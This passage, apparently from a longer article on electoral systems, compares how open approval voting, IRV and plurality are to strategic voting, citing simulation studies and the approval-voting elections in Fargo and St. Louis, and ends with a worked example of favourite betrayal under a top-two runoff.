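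Suppose a group of voters could elect candidate X instead of the winner, W, by approving only X, and some of them like a third candidate, F, best. Those voters can approve F as well. This adds nothing to W's total, so either X or F wins, and F's supporters prefer both to W. With three candidates, they therefore never need to betray F to defeat W.

The ranking of the three rules depends on which risk we count. In the American data, some group could gain by favourite betrayal in 28.9 per cent of three-candidate elections under plurality, 3.1 per cent under IRV and none under approval voting. But approval voting ranks last if we count any insincere ballot, since some group could gain by casting one in 57.8 per cent of these elections.

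Brams and Fishburn's claim that approval voting is the "most strategyproof" system rests on a different comparison from these findings. They consider only single-round rules under which voters do not rank the candidates, which excludes IRV. They also ask which voters have only one sensible ballot under each rule, whereas Green-Armytage asks how often a group could change the result.

Manipulating approval voting is also easier. Green-Armytage tested a simple strategy in which voters give the best rating to the candidate they want to elect and the worst to the sincere winner. It worked in at least 99 per cent of the elections where approval voting could be manipulated, compared with 60 to 77 per cent for IRV, depending on the data. A group that could gain by manipulating approval voting would therefore usually need only simple instructions from its leaders.

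These figures don't measure how much harm manipulation would do. The study counts it as a successful manipulation when Left voters add Centre to their ballots, but that change elects the Condorcet winner. In the example with A, B and C, by contrast, the change can put a minority's candidate in office. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that measuring how often manipulation actually happens and how it affects voters' welfare is a harder problem, which they leave for later work.

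When everyone voted sincerely in the German data, approval voting elected the candidate with the highest total rating in 95.4 per cent of elections, IRV in 94.5 per cent and plurality in 90.3 per cent. The gap between approval voting and IRV is small enough that a modest amount of strategic voting could reverse it.

Wolk and colleagues measure the average incentive for a single voter to vote strategically, which is closer to an ordinary voter's position. Their simulated electorates contain clusters of opinion, and voters see polls with a typical error of five percentage points. Compared with plurality, every rule they tested greatly reduced the need to think about who could win. They conclude that three rules do more to give voters equal weight: STAR, in which voters score the candidates and the top two scorers go to an automatic runoff; a Condorcet method; and approval voting followed by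 a runoff between the top two. IRV and plain approval voting are not among the three. Wolk and colleagues promote STAR, though they say that Quinn's early work on the simulations came before that campaign and had been expected to favour a different rule.

### Approval voting in practice

Few public elections have used approval voting, so there is little evidence of how real voters use it. During the French presidential election of 2002, researchers invited people at a few polling stations to cast an unofficial approval ballot after voting. About 2,600 took part, approving just over three of the 16 candidates on average. Because these ballots did not affect the result, participants had little reason to withhold approvals strategically.

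Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018 and first used it in June 2020 to fill two seats on its city commission. Voters approved an average of slightly more than two candidates each, only a little above the two votes the old rule would have allowed them.

St. Louis adopted approval voting in November 2020 for the first stage of its city elections. In the March 2021 mayoral primary, the four candidates received approvals from about 57, 46, 39 and 14 per cent of voters, or nearly 1.6 approvals per ballot. At least 44 per cent of voters must have approved only one candidate, since everyone else cast at least one extra approval. In the 2025 primary, which also had four candidates, the average was about 1.4. Both averages are above the 1.25 that would have elected Begich in Alaska if second approvals had been evenly spread, but the totals do not show which candidates' supporters approved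 more than one candidate.

Voters who approve only one candidate are not necessarily acting strategically. Some like only that candidate, and many voters rank only one under IRV too.

North Dakota's legislature banned approval voting and IRV in 2025, including in Fargo. Missouri voters approved a constitutional ban on ranked ballots in November 2024, with an exception that protected the St. Louis system.

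St. Louis sends the two candidates with the most approvals to a second election, which removes the guarantee for favourites. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, found that adding a further stage to approval voting can reward insincere ballots. Most strategic voting would still consist of approving fewer candidates, but an example shows that it can include favourite betrayal:

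| Voters | True ranking | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Right first | Right |
| 20 | Left, Centre, Right | Left and Centre |
| 18 | Left, Centre, Right | Left |
| 17 | Centre, Right, Left | Centre |

Right has 45 approvals, Left 38 and Centre 37, so Right and Left go to the runoff, which Right wins by 62 to 38. If two of the 20 voters who approved both Left and Centre stop approving Left, Centre finishes second with 37 to Left's 36 and then beats Right by 55 to 45. Those two voters can get their second choice instead of their last only by withholding approval from Left, their favourite.
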